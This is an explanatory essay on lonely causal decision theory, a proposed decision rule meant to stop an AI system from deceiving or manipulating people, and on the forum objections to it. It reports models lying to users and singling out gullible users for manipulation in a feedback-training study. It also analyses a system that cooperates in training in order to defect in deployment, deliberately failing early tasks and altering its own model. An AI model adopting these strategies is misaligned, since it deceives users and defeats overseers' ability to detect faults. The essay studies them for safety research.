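# Whether learners acquire the concept of an agent, and whether a causal model that tags agents makes AI safer

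## The question and the terms it uses

When a system's objective depends on what somebody does next (clicks, approves, buys), and it plans with an accurate model of people, it can find that manipulating that person is one way to achieve the objective, and perhaps the easiest. Some AI safety proposals try to prevent this by having the system plan as if its actions could not influence other agents, meaning people, other AI systems and its own later self. Manipulating them would then offer no advantage. Such a system needs to identify which things in its model of the world are agents. Researchers disagree about whether a machine-learning system would learn to distinguish agents without anyone building that in, and about whether a system that has learned to do so is safer or more dangerous.

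Small experiments have already produced this manipulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model's booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to talk the user out of the trip. In a therapy setting, the researchers described some users as gullible and dependent on the chatbot and the rest as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to recognise them from their background details and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The users were played by language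 models, and the researchers claim only that a small minority of real people might give feedback of this kind. Using a second model to filter bad conversations out of the training data helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

### The proposal and the dispute it started

In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (August 2021), Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger argued that overseers cannot define deception precisely enough to forbid it, partly because cheating is often easier than detecting it. For example, an AI painter may need less effort to find a picture to plagiarise than its judges need to recognise the plagiarism. Shimi and Hubinger wanted to avoid tackling bad behaviour case by case, so they looked for a broader property that would rule out deception along with some harmless behaviour. Their candidate was lonely causal decision theory (LCDT), under which a system, when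 choosing an action, removes from its model every influence that action would have on an agent's decision.

The rule works only on a model in which the decisions of agents carry a label called an agent tag. Shimi and Hubinger supplied the tags themselves in the decision problems on which they tried the rule, but a system that learns its model from data is given none. They suggested that the concept of an agent might be a natural abstraction, meaning one that many different learners would converge on, roughly as separate human languages each came to have a word for water. In that case, a learned model might tag agents by default. They thought large language models were likely cases, because a model that has to reproduce human writing has to reproduce texts that rely on the idea of agency, often without naming it.

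They offered this as one possibility among their open questions, and added a fallback of training the system to copy the human habit of explaining things by beliefs and goals. Humans often see goals in things that have none, so a system that copied them would tend to make more false tags (non-agents tagged as agents) and fewer missed tags (agents' decisions left untagged). Missed tags are the more dangerous error. If the model represents a person as machinery in which no single part counts as an agent, the rule has nothing to remove and, as Shimi and Hubinger conceded, would permit deceiving that person.

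The disagreement began in the comments under the post. One reader expected LCDT to fail above some level of intelligence because the concept of an agent is so natural to learn. The reader argued that a system that modelled itself as unable to influence agents might still learn that certain inputs to certain biological neural networks further its objective, and act on that. A defender of the rule accepted that learners will naturally acquire some concept of an agent, but replied that this counts in LCDT's favour, since the rule needs agent tags that are accurate or over-inclusive.

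Another reader noted that, in practice, agents are easy to find in a hand-coded game world but may be hard to find in an opaque machine-learned model, where a single variable can represent the vases, conveyor belts and people in a room all at once. The reader still thought imperfect tags would suppress some forms of manipulation.

### Three questions that come apart

The exchange mixes three questions that can have different answers. The first is whether a learner has a concept of agency, meaning that it represents other systems as agents. The second is whether it stores that concept by tagging particular variables, so that a decision rule can look up the tags. The third is whether the learner itself becomes an agent, by coming to choose its outputs for their effects on the world. Below, "learned agency" refers to this third possibility.

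A learner can have the concept of agency without having the tags or being an agent itself. Suppose a predictor, which is a model trained only to predict data, is trained on chess commentaries. It will predict the next sentence better if it tracks what each player is trying to do, so it may well acquire a concept of agency. But it need not have tags. Information about the players' aims can be spread over thousands of internal quantities, none of which represents White's decision, and a rule that cuts every arrow into an agent's decision could not then be applied. The predictor has not acquired aims either. It writes that White sacrifices a knight because such commentaries usually continue that way, and it gains nothing if White wins.

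Shimi and Hubinger wrote that a model might contain the concept of an agent as a natural abstraction "and thus tags it by default". The step from having the concept to tagging agents is the least supported part of their suggestion, because nobody had yet argued for it. They were more careful about the difference between modelling an agent and being one. The defence of LCDT in the comments relies on that difference. A system that simulates a schemer may output schemes, but its own task is only to answer what the schemer would do next. Whether training keeps the two apart in practice is an empirical question.

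A system can also choose actions for their effects on people without having any concept of agency. The models that Williams and colleagues trained steered their users, and steered vulnerable users differently. That behavior could come from an internal model of a person with weaknesses, or from a set of phrases that predict a thumbs-up. The worst case for LCDT is a system that chooses actions for their effects and models people well but does not tag them as agents, because it can manipulate people and LCDT's rule does not apply to it.

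### One small graph

The technical vocabulary needs only one example, which comes from Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*. A recommender system chooses which posts to show a user. The posts affect the user's opinion, and posts and opinion together determine how often the user clicks:

posts → opinion → clicks, with a second arrow running directly from posts → clicks

A causal model is a graph without loops, in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect, together with a rule for how each variable depends on its causes. In Everitt and colleagues' version, the rules are deterministic, and all randomness comes from background variables not shown in the graph.

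An intervention sets a variable from outside to see what else changes. The notation do(opinion = calm) means that the constant value "calm" replaces the rule for opinion. The arrow from posts to opinion then has no effect, while every other rule stays the same. Observing that a user is calm provides evidence about which posts the user has seen, but making the user calm does not. A milder intervention replaces a variable's rule with another rule, so the variable still responds to its causes but in a new way.

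Two kinds of variable, decision nodes and utility nodes, turn a causal model into a decision problem. A decision node, here the posts, has no rule until a decision-maker selects one, which is called a policy. A utility node, here the clicks, measures what the decision-maker is trying to maximise, and no arrows leave it. Shimi and Hubinger draw similar diagrams, but their utility nodes stand for what the system itself values internally, which may differ from the reward its developers used in training.

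Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the action whose causal consequences have the highest expected utility. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For the recommender this gives

EU(d) = Σₒ P(opinion = o | do(posts = d)) × clicks(d, o)

where d is a choice of posts and the sum runs over the possible opinions o. Suppose that apolitical posts leave 10% of users agitated and political posts leave 60% agitated, and that users click as follows.

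| Clicks per ten posts | Calm user | Agitated user |
|---|---|---|
| Apolitical posts | 5 | 5 |
| Political posts | 4 | 9 |

Apolitical posts then earn 5 clicks on average. Political posts earn 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 9 = 7, so CDT selects them. If users' opinions were held where apolitical posts would have left them, with 10% agitated, political posts would earn only 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 9 = 4.5 clicks, fewer than apolitical posts. The whole advantage of political posts therefore comes from agitating people. No one told the recommender to do that, and the objective of getting clicks is enough to produce this behavior.

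Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive, meaning that controlling some variable is a way to gain utility. They prove that a graph with a single decision allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through the variable to a utility node. The test uses only the shape of the graph, so it identifies where manipulation could increase utility but doesn't measure how strong the incentive is. It also assumes that somebody already knows the causal relations.

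CDT is called "causal" because it judges an action by what the action causes and ignores what it is merely a sign of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with two isolated players who think exactly alike and must each decide whether to cooperate. One player's cooperation is strong evidence that the other will cooperate, but does not cause it, so CDT gives that evidence no weight. LCDT goes much further and also disregards the system's real influence whenever it passes through an agent's decision.

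The recommender's graph also shows what a tag would add. Its only decision node belongs to the recommender. The user decides whether to click, but the graph represents the click as an ordinary outcome with a rule attached. A mechanical device that responded to posts with the same probabilities would have the same arrows and numbers. CDT's answer can be computed from this graph alone, but LCDT also requires the information that the click is a person's decision.

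### Myopia and HCH

LCDT is one of several proposals for making a system myopic, meaning that it ignores some class of consequences when it chooses. The class may be defined by time. Mark Xu and Hubinger, in *Open Problems in Myopia*, call an agent time-limited myopic if its time discount rate is zero, by which they mean that later rewards count for nothing. An imitator of this kind never imitates badly today to make tomorrow's imitation easier. A looser version lets the system plan up to a fixed horizon. Shimi and Hubinger objected that nobody knows how to set a horizon long enough for the system to be competent but too short to leave room for deception. They also cited work by Krueger and colleagues in which a discount of zero did not fully remove the incentive for non-myopic behaviour.

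Ignoring influence on agents is a different restriction from limiting the time horizon, and each kind of myopia permits things the other forbids. The recommender above manipulates its users within a single step, so a limit on its time horizon would not stop it. A system that follows LCDT may plan years ahead if no agent is in the causal path. Shimi and Hubinger's example is a system that starts building a paperclip factory and expects its later self to continue. One commenter found "myopia" a misleading name for a system that still plans for its future impact, and the alternatives offered in reply were "selective myopia" and "agent myopia".

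Developers can also build myopia into training without tagging any agents. Filan (2025) interviewed David Lindner of Google DeepMind about one such method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). MONA optimises each action against a human's sense of whether that action is generally good, to prevent a system from gaming its reward over several steps.

A system that expects to have no influence on people is of little use for tasks that involve asking them for things, so Shimi and Hubinger wanted to use it mainly to simulate HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* describes a human who answers questions with the help of a machine. The machine perfectly imitates how the same human would answer with access to the same machine, so copies consult copies without end. Christiano called HCH the best precisely specified model of a human's enlightened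 judgment, but also "a pretty problematic model". Any real system could only approximate HCH.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Constructed decision problems show what a decision rule does once someone has supplied the tags, but not whether a learner would produce them. Philosophical argument can give reasons to expect a concept of agency, and can show how having that concept differs from having a tag. Intervention tests such as those in *Discovering Agents* examine how one decision rule responds to changes in the rules governing other variables. They can locate agents in a system, but they don't show that a learner stores the result. Theorems establish what a learner must represent under stated conditions. Experiments on trained models bear most directly on representation, though a representation that researchers can read is not necessarily a tag that a decision rule can use. Observing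 deployed systems gives evidence of their behaviour, which bears mainly on learned agency.

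## How the rule that ignores influence on agents works

LCDT makes the same calculation as CDT, but on an altered causal model. The procedure, which *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* describes in words and diagrams, has five steps.

1. Take the causal model of the situation, with its agent tags.
2. Find every tagged decision downstream of the action, meaning that a path of arrows leads to it from the action. The system's own later decisions count.
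3. On each of these paths, cut the last arrow, which is the one that enters the tagged decision.
4. Replace the rule for each of these decisions with a fixed probability distribution. To compute it, start from a prior over the system's own action, meaning a probability for each thing the system might do, and average the other agent's responses using those probabilities as weights.
5. Choose the action with the highest expected utility in the altered model, as CDT would.

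For one other agent, let D be the system's action, H the other agent's decision, U the utility and π the prior. The two rules then score an action d as follows:

CDT(d) = Σₕ P(H = h | do(D = d)) × U(d, h)

LCDT(d) = Σₕ P\*(h) × U(d, h), where P\*(h) = Σ_d′ π(d′) × P(H = h | do(D = d′))

CDT and LCDT differ only in the probability of the other agent's decision, which depends on d under CDT but is the same for every d under LCDT.

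*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) writes CDT's score as the expected utility given do(D = d) and what the system has observed. Its graphs include a probability distribution over the decision, which ordinary decision diagrams leave unspecified. LCDT needs such a distribution for its fourth step.

Because the rule removes only the last arrow, the one into the other agent's decision, everything between the action and that decision still responds to the action. If a system sends someone a message, the altered model still has the message arriving in that person's inbox, but the person's decision no longer depends on it. Koen Holtman, who compared LCDT with related designs in the comments under the post, noted that counterfactual oracles break the first link in the chain instead. These are proposed question-answering systems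 that answer as though nobody will read the answer.

### A report to a manager

Suppose a system has to send a manager either a plain report or a flattering one. The manager approves with probability 0.3 after the plain report and 0.8 after the flattering one. Approval adds 10 to the system's score, and the extra work of flattery subtracts 1. These numbers are invented.

| | Plain report | Flattering report |
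|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 |
| LCDT, even prior | 0.55 × 10 = 5.5 | 0.55 × 10 − 1 = 4.5 |

A CDT agent chooses the flattering report. An LCDT agent cuts the arrow from the report to the manager's decision and fixes the chance of approval at 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55. Flattery then has a downside and no benefit, so the LCDT agent chooses the plain report.

This result does not depend on the prior being even. If the prior gives the flattering report probability q, the fixed chance of approval is 0.3 + 0.5q. The plain report then scores 3 + 5q and the flattering one 2 + 5q, so the plain report scores 1 more whatever q is.

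The LCDT scores are poor forecasts. A plain report earns 3 on average, not the 5.5 that LCDT predicts. A system that follows LCDT here earns 4 less than one that follows CDT, but it has no incentive to flatter.

LCDT removes only the incentive that runs through the manager. If flattery took no extra effort, both reports would score 3 + 5q, and something outside the rule would have to break the tie. If the flattering report took slightly less effort to write, LCDT would select it, although the effect on the manager would play no part in the choice.

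### When the prior matters

Shimi and Hubinger did not know how a system should compute a prior over its own decisions, but they found that the prior made no difference in their test problems. By their account, the prior can affect the system's choice only if the action and an agent downstream of it both influence the same later variable, and the action does so by a path with no agent in it.

Both conditions hold in the report example, because the report and the approval both affect the system's utility. The prior still drops out of the calculation there, because flattery lowers that utility by the same amount whether or not the manager approves. It doesn't drop out in the earlier recommender example, because political posts get more clicks when the user is agitated.

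Suppose someone tags the user's opinion as an agent's decision, and let q now be the prior probability of political posts. The altered model fixes the share of agitated users at 0.1 + 0.5q. Political posts then score 4.5 + 2.5q clicks and apolitical posts score 5, so LCDT chooses political posts whenever q is above 0.2. A prior that favours political posts would therefore be self-fulfilling. If someone tagged the click instead, every path from the posts to the utility would pass through a tagged decision, and LCDT would be indifferent between all posts.

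The same issue arises with the system's later self. Suppose a system can start a paperclip factory for its later self to finish. The later decision to continue is tagged, so the system ignores any influence its present action has on that decision. But it still counts the physical effects of starting the factory that don't pass through an agent, and these make continuing more productive. If starting the factory reduces total value by 1 and finishing it adds 10, the system starts whenever the prior probability that its later self will continue is above 10%.

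One commenter pointed out that the system's ability to plan depends on the prior over its own later actions. If it is expected to do nothing after the present moment, it will never begin a plan that takes several steps, but if its later self is expected to choose much as it does now, it can make long-term plans again. Shimi confirmed this reading and said that he did not know where the prior should come from.

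Holtman found that the definition also leaves open whether the prior may depend on events before the decision. He proposed making this a setting that developers could tune, giving up some effectiveness to suppress manipulation more. That is reasonable as engineering, but it means "LCDT" names a family of rules that can lead to different decisions.

### Why the system can still learn

The cuts apply only when the system chooses an action. In Holtman's description, the system keeps one model as accurate as it can and builds a second by cutting links. It finds the best action in the second model and performs that action in the real world. It then observes what happens and updates the first model.

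The system in the report example could therefore learn, from its own past reports or from other people's, that flattery raises approval from 30% to 80%. When it next chose a report, it would again build a model in which the report has no effect on approval. The system still has the knowledge needed for manipulation, but LCDT keeps that knowledge out of the calculation it uses to choose a report.

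A commenter asked whether a system able to build a causal model would notice the missing arrows and put them back. Hubinger replied that the system should know the influence exists but not act on it. It also should not replace LCDT with another rule, because changing itself would help only through its own later decisions, and LCDT cuts the arrows into those. Shimi added that the system chooses using only the cut model, which lacks the information that would reveal the cuts. Both replies assume that the system implements LCDT exactly and that no other part of it uses the accurate model to choose actions.

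### The authors' test problems

Researchers had previously compared myopic decision rules on classic puzzles such as Newcomb's problem, in which someone fills boxes based on a prediction of which ones a chooser will take. Shimi and Hubinger found that this obscured the trade-off between capability and deception, so they designed simpler problems. Some test whether the rule can still do useful work, and two test whether it avoids deception. In the self-modification versions, the system can first change the algorithm that will make its decision.

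| Problem | Wanted result | CDT | LCDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate a human | Choose the human's likelier action | Does so | Does so |
| The same, with self-modification | Leave itself unchanged | Does so | Indifferent |
| Imitate a human repeatedly | Match the human every time | Fails early on purpose | Matches |
| Approval computed directly | Choose the approved action | Does so | Does so |
| Approval given by a human | Choose the approved action | Does so | Indifferent |
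| Either approval problem, with self-modification | Leave itself unchanged | Does so | Indifferent |
| Imitate HCH | Output HCH's action | Does so | Does so |
| The same, with self-modification | Leave itself and its model of HCH unchanged | Alters the model | Indifferent |
| (N,M)-deception | Always defect | Defects only sometimes | Always defects |

In the plain imitation problem, a human chooses action a with probability ¼ and action b with probability ¾, and the system earns 1 if it makes the same choice. No arrow runs from the system to the human, so LCDT cuts no arrows. Both rules choose b, which has an expected reward of 0.75, compared with 0.25 for a.

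Self-modification is a problem for CDT when the system imitates HCH, because the system can modify its own internal model of HCH. If it earns utility by matching that model, a CDT system will change the model to always give the same answer, which is easier to match. LCDT cuts every arrow leading out of the self-modification decision, so changing the model scores no better than leaving it alone.

The entries marked "indifferent" are weaker results than they may look. Shimi and Hubinger assume that an indifferent system takes the option that uses the fewest resources, which here is doing nothing. That tie-break is plausible, but it isn't part of LCDT. If a modification saved a little computation through a path without agents, the rule would favour it.

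Repeated imitation gives the system a reason to do badly now to earn more later. In an example with n rounds, the system knows what the human will do in each of the first n − 1 rounds and earns 1 for each match. A match in the last round earns 2n. If the system failed every earlier round, the human copies its action in the last round; otherwise the human chooses at random. A system that always tries to match expects n − 1 + ½ × 2n = 2n − 1, while one that deliberately fails every round before the last earns 2n. With three rounds, the totals are 5 and 6.

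A system using CDT fails on purpose to gain that extra 1. LCDT cuts the arrows from each of the system's actions to the human's last choice and to the system's own later choices. In the resulting model, early failures bring no later reward, so the system matches the human in every early round. In the last round, it may choose either action.

### The deception problem

The (N,M)-deception problem models a system that can't tell whether it is still in training. The system goes through N training rounds, each with an overseer, and then M deployment rounds without one. In every round it either cooperates or defects, and it forgets which rounds it has already been through. Defecting earns 1 in training, where it also ends the run, and 4 in deployment. Cooperating throughout earns 0.

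Take one round of each kind, and suppose the system settles in advance on a probability d of defecting in any round. It earns 1 with probability d, and it earns 4 if it cooperates in training and then defects, which has probability (1 − d)d. Its expected utility is

d + 4d(1 − d) = 5d − 4d²

This is largest, at about 1.56, when d = 5/8. Always defecting would earn only 1, so the best plan is to behave well some of the time to have a chance of getting past the overseer. The system then defects in training 62.5% of the time and gets through to defect in deployment about 23% of the time.

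Shimi and Hubinger take their 1/3 probability of defecting from analyses of an older puzzle, the absent-minded driver. The driver comes to two exits that look the same and can't remember whether he has already passed the first. The forum post *The Absent-Minded Driver* gives the payoffs as 0 for the first exit, 4 for the second and 1 for driving past both. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, the expected payoff is p² + 4p(1 − p). This is highest when p = 2/3, so the driver should exit with probability 1/3. That result depends on a payoff of 0 for the first exit and 1 for driving past both, but the text of the LCDT post swaps these two payoffs.

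Researchers also disagreed about whether the driver should stick to a plan made in advance. Piccione and Rubinstein, who introduced the puzzle, saw a paradox in comparing the plan with the decision at the exit. Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations at the two stages differ but do not conflict. As *The Forgetful Passenger* restates their result, the decision that is best in advance is also best at the time of action. On that view, 5/8 is a fair figure for a CDT system in the deception problem as stated.

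The main conclusion still holds after the correction. For any number of rounds of each kind, the best advance plan includes some cooperation in front of the overseer. If c = 1 − d is the probability of cooperating, the system's expected utility is 1 + 3cᴺ − 4cᴺ⁺ᴹ. This is largest when cᴹ = 3N / (4(N + M)), which always puts c strictly between 0 and 1.

With one training round and ten deployment rounds, the best advance probability of defecting is about 0.24, well below 5/8. This contradicts a side remark in the post, where Shimi and Hubinger suggest that the probability might approach 1 when deployment rounds greatly outnumber training rounds. A system with many later chances to defect can defect rarely in each round, which makes it more likely to get past the overseer.

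Under LCDT, by contrast, the system defects every time. In a training round, the action takes effect through the overseer, and LCDT cuts the arrow to the overseer's decision, so cooperating and defecting score the same. In a single deployment round, defecting scores 4 and cooperating scores 0. Defecting therefore has the higher expected score if there is any chance that the round is a deployment round.

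### Why a system that always defects is useful

The aim is a system that always defects, even though Shimi and Hubinger agree that a truly aligned AI would always cooperate. The payoffs in this problem reward defection, and a decision rule can't change what the system values, but it can change whether the system's behaviour in training reveals those values. A system that defects in front of the overseer shows its developers the fault while they can still correct it, whereas one that cooperates now and defects later hides it from them.

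Hubinger wrote in the comments that LCDT is supposed to ensure that the system defects in deployment if and only if it defects in training. Developers could then adjust the system until it behaved well in training, without worrying that it was pretending. A commenter had objected that an LCDT system might delete itself to free up disk space, since it would calculate that its later self would produce the same output regardless. Hubinger accepted the example but was untroubled by it, because such a system would delete itself in training too. LCDT was meant to produce a system that never deceives, and making it safe in other respects was a separate job.

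Repairing bad incentives once training has exposed them remains an unsolved problem, and Shimi said he did not know how to do it. A commenter also pointed out that a system with no reason to hide a fault has no reason to reveal it, but thought this acceptable because active concealment is the main worry.

The deception problem offers the system the same two options in training and deployment. Detection may be harder in practice, because a harmful option could first appear in deployment. Nobody would have seen the system choose that option in training, even if the system concealed nothing.

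### Variants the authors dropped

Shimi and Hubinger originally planned to present several myopic decision theories side by side, but LCDT did so much better than the others that they focused the post on it.

LCDT[N] relaxes the rule by letting influence pass through N decisions before cutting it. LCDT[0] is LCDT itself, and as N grows the rule approaches CDT. Even N = 1 is too high. In the report example, LCDT[1] would count the manager's approval and flatter, as CDT does. In the test problems, LCDT[1] deliberately fails early in repeated imitation, and it no longer consistently defects in the deception problem because it considers its effect on the overseer. It also modifies itself in every problem that allows self-modification, except plain imitation.

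Symmetric CDT cuts the arrows between all agents, including those that have nothing to do with the system. This amounts to expecting every other agent to follow LCDT too. Symmetric CDT gives the same answer as LCDT when there is only one manager, but it can't represent agents who influence one another. It would therefore model HCH very inaccurately, because no copy could affect another.

Nash LCDT makes the same cuts as LCDT and then assumes that the other agents will do whatever is worst for the system. In the report example, the manager would always refuse, so the plain report would score 0 and still beat the flattering one, which would score −1. But in several of the test problems, including when a human gives the approval, this pessimism makes the rule rank all actions equally. The authors also doubted that a system this pessimistic could be competitive. A further version, Nash CDT, has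 the same faults, although it leaves the arrows in place so that the hostile agents can respond to what the system does.

### What the rule gives up, and what it is for

LCDT fails outright when a human gives the approval. Even if the system knows which answer the human wants, giving that answer scores no better than giving any other, because LCDT treats the human's response as fixed. For the same reason, as Shimi and Hubinger acknowledge, the system cannot usefully ask a human to open a door.

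How much the rule limits a system depends on where the reward comes from. Holtman observed that a system rewarded directly by a person would calculate that any random behaviour would do equally well. If the reward came from a sensor with no agent tag, the system could still pursue it and would have less incentive to deceive bystanders. Researchers disagree about whether a system limited to such tasks would be capable enough to make the rule worth using.

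Simulating HCH, the use that Shimi and Hubinger had in mind, doesn't require influencing any agent. The system earns utility when its output matches what HCH would produce. It can't influence HCH's answer, but it can improve the match by changing its own output, and there is no agent on the causal path from that output to the match. LCDT therefore lets the system try to predict HCH well, but removes the shortcut of making HCH easier to predict. Shimi expected such simulation to be more powerful than ordinary imitation learning because it can reproduce idealised processes that nobody has observed.

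A related proposal has the same structure, but the agent that a system might influence is its own later self. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting*, published in April 2026, aims to get long-range forecasts from models that pursue only results someone can check soon after they answer. At each step, the model predicts what it will predict at the next step and is scored against that next prediction. Only the last prediction is scored against the real outcome. An ordinary planner might choose an early forecast to sway the later one. Under LCDT, the later forecast would be a tagged decision that the present one can't affect, so the system could score well only by predicting it.

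Shimi and Hubinger expected two safety benefits from simulation. First, a system that has to model a process explicitly should be easier to understand than a network that training has selected only for behaving like it. Second, a system that simulates many different processes, as some researchers think language models do, would have no incentive to make its users more predictable.

A commenter questioned the first benefit, objecting that the system's causal model might be a single opaque box that takes in data and outputs HCH's answer, and that LCDT would work well with that. Shimi replied that a competitive system would have to represent the human in more detail, and that with a causal model people could at least see which part stands for the human. He admitted that he was relying on a mental picture of such a model. The commenter shared the intuition but saw no principled reason for it.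 Holtman had already noted that LCDT is defined without specifying where the causal model comes from. If training supplies it, most of the system's skill comes from a process that LCDT doesn't govern.

A faithful simulator would also pass on any deceptive answer that HCH gave. In the comments, Shimi wrote that his co-author Hubinger would probably regard HCH as a suitable process without deception, but Shimi was less convinced himself.

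## Constructed cases in which the rule fails

LCDT removes only the influence on tagged decisions, so a wrong tag changes what the system does. Most of the cases below come from the comments under *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, where readers tried to construct situations in which a system following the rule would still manipulate people or do something worse. In several of them, the rule fails even when every tag is right.

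### When the manager has no tag

In the earlier example, a system must send a manager either a plain report or a flattering one. If its model doesn't tag the manager's approval as an agent's decision, LCDT has no arrow to cut and makes the same calculation as CDT. The flattering report scores 7 and the plain one scores 3, so the system sends the flattering report.

A model can fail to tag the manager as an agent and still predict the manager's behavior as well as a model that does. Suppose it represents the manager as a thousand variables for attention, mood, memory and so on, each with an ordinary rule. Together, these variables could predict the 30% and 80% approval rates exactly.

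A commenter described the same problem for the system's own later self. A system that treats its later decisions as beyond its influence might still discover that changing a few logic gates in a processor brings about the outcomes it wants. The reply was that the model should identify when it is splitting an agent into parts and keep treating the whole as beyond the system's influence. This describes the desired result but gives no method for achieving it. The parts could inherit the tag from the whole, but only if the model already has a variable for the whole and a record of which parts belong to it.

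The same commenter suggested that the system might learn from statistics that people responded usefully 90% of the time when similar systems took some action, and then value the action at 0.9 times the value of that response. The reply was that only an imperfect implementation would do this. That is true if the pattern depends on a tagged decision, but if the manager has no tag, the system keeps the pattern and uses it.

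Shimi and Hubinger treat a tag as either present or absent. A learned model might instead hold it with some degree of confidence, and the rule can be extended to cover that. Let q now stand for the model's confidence that the manager is an agent, and weight the LCDT scores by q and the CDT scores by 1 − q. Flattery is 4 ahead under CDT and 1 behind under LCDT, so

advantage of flattery = 4(1 − q) − q = 4 − 5q

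The plain report scores higher only if q is above 0.8. A system that is 70% confident that the manager is an agent still flatters, because flattery scores higher by 0.5.

The threshold depends on the stakes. Flattery raises the expected value of approval by 5 and has a downside of 1, so the system has to disregard more than four fifths of the gain before flattery stops being the better choice. If approval were worth 100 instead of 10, the gain would be 50 and the system would need a confidence above 0.98. If flattery had no downside, any doubt would make it the better choice. This version of the rule is therefore weakest where manipulation benefits the system most.

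The same formula applies when only some of a manager's parts are tagged. If the tagged parts carry a share q of flattery's effect on approval, and the effects add up, the remaining gain is 5(1 − q) and flattery's advantage is again 4 − 5q.

Even a small error rate makes at least one error likely when a system deals with many people. Suppose it reports to twenty managers and has an independent 5% chance of failing to tag each one. The probability that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Flattery scores 1 less than a plain report if the manager is tagged and 4 more if not, so the system would flatter only the managers it had failed to tag. The models that Williams and colleagues trained similarly singled out gullible users.

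### When a thermostat has one

A false tag makes the system ignore a useful tool. Suppose turning a dial has a utility of −1 and makes a thermostat warm the room, which has a utility of 5. CDT scores turning the dial at 4 and leaving it at 0. If the model tags the thermostat's response as an agent's decision, LCDT fixes the probability of warmth in advance at w. Turning the dial then scores 5w − 1 and leaving it scores 5w, so the system leaves the dial alone and the room stays cold.

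Each error changes the system's real score by 4. The missed tag lets it earn 4 by flattery, and the false tag prevents it from earning 4 harmlessly. When a false tag leaves a room cold, the people in it notice and can ask a developer to find the cause. A missed tag makes the system appear more successful, because it averages 7 and a correctly tagged system averages 3. Developers who compared two models by their scores would choose the one that had missed the tag, and training on the same scores could also push a model toward missing it.

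A missed tag can also undermine the main safety argument for the rule, which is that the system shows its faults during training. If the overseer in the deception problem has no tag, the system plans as CDT does. With one round of each kind, it then behaves well in training 37.5% of the time in order to reach deployment.

These differences support Shimi and Hubinger's preference for too many tags over too few, but extra tags can still do harm. Suppose turning the dial up saves the system 0.1 in effort, but the thermostat then overheats a cupboard of medicine worth 5. With the false tag, the system counts the 0.1 and ignores the medicine, so it turns the dial up. The tag removes the system's reason to avoid triggering the thermostat as a side effect, along with any reason to use it deliberately.

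### Copying the human habit of seeing agents

Shimi and Hubinger's fallback is to have the system copy this habit. Doing so would bias it towards tagging things that aren't agents, which is the safer error, and human language would supply plenty of examples.

People's habit of over-attributing agency may not prevent the errors that matter most. They apply it to things they encounter whole, such as a car that won't start, but not to one of a thousand variables that together make up a manager's mood. If the learned model divides people in ways that no human does, it has no human labels to copy.

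People also describe other people without mentioning agency when that suits their purpose. For example, *Agent Incentives* draws a recommender graph that represents the user's click as an ordinary outcome. A marketing team does much the same when it speaks of a 3% conversion rate. A system that imitated such descriptions would learn to leave out the agent tag in the settings where it stands to gain from influencing people.

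Each false tag also limits the system's planning further. A system that treated cars, markets and thermostats as agents couldn't plan through any of them. Developers would then have a reason to remove some tags, and would have to judge which ones. The proposal could still reduce missed tags for whole people in ordinary descriptions, but it doesn't solve the case of the manager in parts.

### Holtman's critique

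LCDT doesn't specify which variables in a learned model count as decisions. Koen Holtman gave the example of a single variable that covers vases, conveyor belts and people. Tagging that variable as a decision stops the system from using the conveyor belt, while leaving it untagged lets the system manipulate the people. Holtman suggested splitting the variable to separate out the people, which engineers call factoring the state, but a person or an algorithm would have to identify where to split it.

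The report example supports his view that imperfect tags would still suppress some manipulation. CDT favours any flattery whose loss is smaller than its gain of 5. If the model assigns only a 50% probability to the manager being an agent, the gain counts as 2.5 under the extended rule, so the system gives up flattery whose loss is greater than 2.5. It still uses flattery whose loss is 1. Imperfect tags therefore remove the manipulations with the largest losses first and leave those with small losses.

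Holtman had pointed out that the prior is a free parameter, and he tried to show with a football example that a badly chosen one could bring deception back. A system close to the goal has to shoot left or right, and the goalkeeper must choose a side before seeing the kick. The system is stronger on the left. Holtman argued that if its prior gives a high probability to kicking left, the modelled goalkeeper will tend to go left, and the system will do best by kicking right. He recommended a random prior to remove the benefit of surprise.

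Holtman's original example was wrong. A goalkeeper who moves at the same moment as the kick is not causally downstream of it, so LCDT cuts no causal links and never uses the prior. Holtman accepted this correction and edited his comment to say that the example needs repeated shots and a goalkeeper who learns from earlier ones. The person who corrected him also doubted that an unexpected kick would count as deception, since it reveals the system's goal. The football example therefore does not show that the prior can produce deception.

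Overall, Holtman judged that LCDT could serve as one safety mechanism within a larger design. He considered limits on the time horizon and steep discounting of later rewards equally useful and imperfect.

### The burnt kite

Joe Collman's objection applies even if the model tags everyone correctly. In his example, a person is flying a kite, and the system can either make a friendly remark or burn the kite. The person can move the kite left, move it right or gesture angrily. Burning the kite changes which of these actions are possible, but LCDT doesn't allow the system's action to affect the person's decision.

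Suppose, as Collman did, that the system's prior probability of burning the kite is 10%. Suppose also that a person with a kite is equally likely to take any of the three actions, and that a person without one can only gesture. LCDT then fixes the probability that the person is moving the kite at 0.9 × ⅔ = 0.6. When the system considers burning the kite, the kite is gone in its altered model, but the person still has a 60% chance of moving it.

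Collman argued that this problem is everywhere, because almost any action with consequences changes, at least slightly, what some agent can do later. A system that influences no agents would have to believe either that its actions do nothing or that the world contains contradictions like the kite. He didn't see how it could then make reliable predictions.

Shimi answered that the system treats the person's expectation about what it will do as already formed and fixed. Hubinger accepted that the altered model is incoherent and asked what harm that would do. The incoherence wouldn't affect what the system learns, and simulating HCH doesn't require changing anyone's options.

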